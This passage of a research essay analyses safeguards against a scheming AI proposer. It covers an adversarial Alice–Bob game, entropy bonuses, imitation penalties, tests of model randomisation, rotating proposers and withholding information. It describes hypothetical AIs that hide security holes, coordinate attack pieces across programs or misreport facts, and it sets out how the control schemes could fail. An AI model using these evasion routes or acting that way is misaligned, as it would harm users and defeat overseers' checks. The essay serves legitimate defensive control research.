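In reinforcement learning, developers can encourage variety by adding a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its choices. A related method, GFlowNets, trains a model to give each answer with a probability proportional to its reward, which would leave no room for a hidden message if the training succeeded perfectly. Pfau and Irving expect perfect success to be unachievable in most cases. When training is imperfect, a model can get most of the entropy bonus without becoming safer. Suppose a program has 120 bits of freedom in its variable names and one bit that decides whether it has a security hole.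 A model that randomises the names but always includes the hole has 120 of the 121 possible bits of entropy, or 99% of the maximum.

Their alternative is a game between two models, Alice and Bob, based on a suggestion by the researcher David "Davidad" Dalrymple. For each query:

1. Bob chooses a classifier, a rule that marks some answers as "evil", and keeps it secret from Alice.
2. Alice gives an answer.
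3. If Bob's classifier doesn't mark her answer as evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob has to produce a substitute that scores about as well and isn't evil by the same rule. He wins if he can.

Bob's rule doesn't have to describe anything harmful, because the game penalises Alice for favouring any kind of answer that she could have avoided without lowering the score.

Suppose four answers are equally good, and Alice gives one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Bob's best move is to mark every answer as evil except one of the rare ones, which he can always offer as his substitute. He then wins whenever Alice gives any other answer, which is 90% of the time. If Alice gives each answer a quarter of the time, Bob wins 75% of the time whichever answer he exempts. If he picks the exempt answer at random, she can't do better than this. Pfau and Irving argue that with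 unlimited computing power and answers that are simply good or bad by the score, the game has only one equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own), and that in it Alice chooses uniformly among all the high-scoring answers.

To draw a conclusion about harm from this, they add a "symmetric solutions assumption", that every bad answer has a good one nearby with a similar score. This would hold if every bad answer were a good one with some subtle flaw that could be removed without changing the score much. If each bad answer has a good partner of its own, at least half of the high-scoring answers are good, and so are at least half of Alice's.

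Each vulnerable program needs a different clean partner, but the assumption as stated doesn't guarantee that. Ten different holes could turn one clean program into ten vulnerable ones, all near that same clean program. A uniform choice among the eleven would be clean only 9% of the time. Sorting programs are far worse, because each correct one has about 2³²⁰ faulty variants that pass the tests. An owner would be much better off relying on programmers' ordinary habits than choosing uniformly from everything that passes. Pfau and Irving say that "near" still needs a formal definition.

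They also acknowledge that, with unlimited computing power, the game leads to the same result as a perfect entropy bonus. They hope it will do better in practice because the owner can limit Bob to a small set of classifiers, such as those a short prompt can define. An answer would then count as evil if a language model assigns it a lower probability with Bob's prompt than without it. Bob might write that the program stores all its data in Europe, which would make a program that stores data elsewhere less likely. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would gain little by shuffling names and would have to vary things that people can describe.

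This depends on short prompts being able to describe every harmful property. The game also fails if Alice and Bob share a goal, because Bob could decline to use the classifiers that would expose her.

### Whether one half is good enough

The commenter who had described the adviser's omissions as underperformance also doubted that the game was heading in the right direction. If Bob can use a classifier for some harmful property, he can probably use its reverse too. Suppose he has only two classifiers, one that marks programs with a security hole as evil and one that marks programs without a hole as evil. If Alice always writes clean programs, Bob uses the second and always wins, so her best strategy is to include a hole half the time. A model that used to write clean code would then learn to write vulnerable code by playing the game. The commenter also saw no way to reduce the harm from half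 the time to almost never.

A defender of the game replied that choosing answers in proportion to their reward should nearly always produce good ones. A model that always behaves well would then already be close to the equilibrium, and Bob would gain little from reversed classifiers. The commenter pointed out that this assumes the ideal randomisation that the limited set of classifiers was supposed to replace. This objection seems right, and the faulty sorting programs suggest that even ideal randomisation might not be safe.

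Another answer in the same discussion is stronger. Most short prompts have nothing to do with safety, so if Alice is harmless, Bob will mostly use prompts that expose her other habits, such as always proposing the same kind of experiment. But if she has a hidden aim, he will use prompts she neglects because of it. She may still write some harmful answers, but will struggle to make them all serve the same aim.

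The value of randomising depends on the threat. A scheme that needs 20 particular choices would rarely arise by chance. But if an attacker needs a hole in only one of 20 programs, and half of all programs have one, the attack fails only about once in a million tries. The defender of the game accepts this difference. Preventing every harmful answer would require classifiers that enforce good behaviour to far outnumber those that can detect specific harms, and the defender doubts that they do for holes in code.

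### Staying close to what people write

The commenter's own preference was to keep the model close to human behaviour. At random points, a person takes over a partly finished answer and continues it as well and as safely as possible. The developer trains a second model to imitate these continuations, then penalises the main model for departing from them. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

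D = Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y) / q(y))

where p(y) is the probability that the model continues with y, and q(y) is the probability that a person would. If the model always makes a choice that people make half the time, the penalty is 1 bit. If people make that choice once in 1,000 times, it is about 10 bits. The penalty therefore discourages unusual choices most strongly, and it doesn't treat all passing programs as equal. The faulty variants of a sorting program, for example, would be expensive.

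*An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, the post that set out the method, gives a rough estimate of how well imitation works in an easy case. An AI has to complete a billion simple classification tasks, and people do about one in 100 of them to provide training examples. Training removes intentional errors quickly, so the model would make at most a few on those examples. That suggests a few hundred intentional errors across the billion tasks, or around one in 10 million. This estimate is calculated rather than measured, and long pieces of code are harder to imitate than single labels.

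The reply in defence of the game agreed that such a penalty would be worth having, but objected that it limits the model to human ability and needs a steady supply of people to continue the model's answers. Neither may be acceptable for AI that does advanced research. The commenter had considered using the base model (the language model before its later training) instead of people, but worried that it might have hidden aims or be much less capable than a person.

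Imitation also preserves bad human habits, such as those that left holes in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. If people omit a check 99% of the time, a model that always omits it incurs a penalty of only 0.01 bits. The method therefore defends better against a proposer with a strange goal than against one with ordinary carelessness.

Neither side had experimental results for the game. In *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, UK AISI later listed tests of GFlowNets, entropy bonuses, divergence penalties and diversity games among the questions on which it knew of no earlier work. The game still appears to be untested in late 2026.

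### Whether language models can randomise

However, experiments have tested a simpler question that affects any such scheme, namely whether a language model can choose at random when asked. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models to pick one of two letters with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%. Each decision was made in a fresh conversation. In some runs, the models could call a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. For runs in which the models reasoned before answering, the table shows how far their actual frequencies were from the stated probabilities, averaged over nine probabilities.

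| Model | Average error without the tool | Average error with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 points | 2.1 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 points | 1.0 points |

Because the number of trials was limited, even perfect randomisation would give an error of about 2.5 points for the first three models and 1.3 for the others. The models therefore followed their instructions almost exactly when they had the tool, but hardly randomised without it. When the probabilities were unequal, four of the six chose the likelier letter every time, so if told to do something 10% of the time, they never did it.

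Showing the models their earlier choices replaced one pattern with another. In all 48 sequences of ten choices between two equally likely letters, Gemma picked each letter exactly five times. Fair coin flips would split evenly in about 12 of the 48.

Later training may be part of the cause. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 with versions further trained to follow instructions. The models played a hiding game against an opponent who knew each model's probabilities and always searched the most likely place. The larger base model escaped 75% of the time and Meta's instruction-trained version 31%, while a random player would escape about 86% of the time. The trained versions also strongly favoured 7 when asked for a random number from 0 to 10.

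A random-number tool only helps if the model uses it. Foster also had the models play a version of matching pennies, in which one player does better by matching the other's choice and the other does better by not matching. The matching player gets a larger prize for matching on one option, "Top". In equilibrium that player should still choose Top half the time, however large the prize, because otherwise the opponent could take advantage. Gemma requested a random number in 98% of its decisions when the prizes were symmetric, but in only 7% when they weren't. Even with the tool available, four of the six models were predictable enough that an opponent who had studied them could earn between 4% and 14% more than in equilibrium. In a sample of Gemma's answers from runs without the tool, the model worked out the correct mixture every time and then argued for a single choice.

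Foster tested prompts, but training on a game like Pfau and Irving's might teach a model to randomise properly. Until then, an owner would do better to draw the random number herself. She could ask for ten programs and pick one of the acceptable ones at random. But the proposer still writes all ten, and if they all have the same flaw, the one she picks will have it too.

### Several proposers

The ten programs could also come from different models. Suppose an owner assigns each task to one of four models at random. One model always makes the choice that a harmful scheme needs, and the others make it half the time by chance. The probability of that choice is then 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2, or 5/8, for each task. A scheme that needs 20 such choices would succeed about once in 12,000 attempts, whereas it would succeed every time if the harmful model did all the tasks.

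Rotating among models works only if the other models don't share the tendency, and they often do. In Foster's symmetric game, all six models, from five different developers, chose the first option in the list at least 96% of the time when they played the matching side. Rotating among them would have added almost no variety, and neither would rotating among the models that all left the same check out of their DNS resolvers. UK AISI lists as an open question how to tell whether pieces of evidence from AI systems are independent. An owner should therefore measure how often her models make the same unscored choices before she relies on having several.

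### Telling the proposer less

A proposer can only act on the information it has. In the test with Company A's storage service, the owner could call the two services "storage 1" and "storage 2" in everything the model reads and put the real names back afterwards. A model trying to help Company A would then be unable to identify its service, and a model that habitually picks familiar names would see none to pick.

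However, an honest model needs information too. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies this trade-off with a medical example. A treatment would help 40% of patients. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0. Without further information, the best policy is to treat nobody, for an average of 0.

The designer then gives an AI new information that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how each group relates to the need for treatment. In the best case, the smaller group is exactly the patients who need treatment. An honest AI reports this, and the designer averages 0.4. A hostile AI could instead report that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the overall share the designer already knows. The designer then treats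 the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and averages −0.6. If these were the only two possibilities, the designer would have to be more than 60% sure that the AI is honest before sharing the information.

Sharing less information limits the damage. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment, and the new information separates 1% of patients from the rest. A hostile AI can get that 1% treated wrongly, but it can't make a case for treating the other 99%, because the evaluator knows that at most about a quarter of them need it. The information can also benefit at most 1% of patients. Fudenberg and Liang show that the best compromise is to reveal information that identifies rare groups with a high need for treatment but doesn't distinguish among the other patients.

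The model assumes that the AI knows the whole truth and is either entirely helpful or entirely hostile. It also assumes that the designer has good statistics to check the report against. In a search over programs, the owner often has no such statistics for the properties she doesn't score. But the same reasoning still supports withholding facts that the task doesn't need, such as who the customer is.

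### A test with vulnerable code

When asked about the game's prospects, a respondent in the discussion proposed training a model to imitate code with security holes, then training it on the game. If the model's rate of vulnerable code fell back to normal after a number of training steps roughly proportional to the number of bad examples, the respondent would be fairly confident that the method was useful.

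The experiment would need comparison groups. Ordinary training on more code might also lower the rate of vulnerabilities, so some copies of the model should get that instead, and others should get an entropy bonus or a penalty for departing from human code. All the copies should keep the same score on the functional tests, since a model can easily avoid security holes by writing programs that don't work. Even full success would remove only the vulnerabilities above the normal rate, which can itself be high, as tests by Wu and colleagues showed.

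Imitating vulnerable code also gives a model a tendency to write it, but not necessarily a goal. The strongest claim for the game is that it stops a proposer from coordinating its choices. To test this, a second version of the experiment could teach the model to leave pieces of a single attack in separate programs, like the error log, shared folder and backup script that together exposed customers' data. Researchers could then count how often the pieces still fit together after training, regardless of whether the number of holes had changed.
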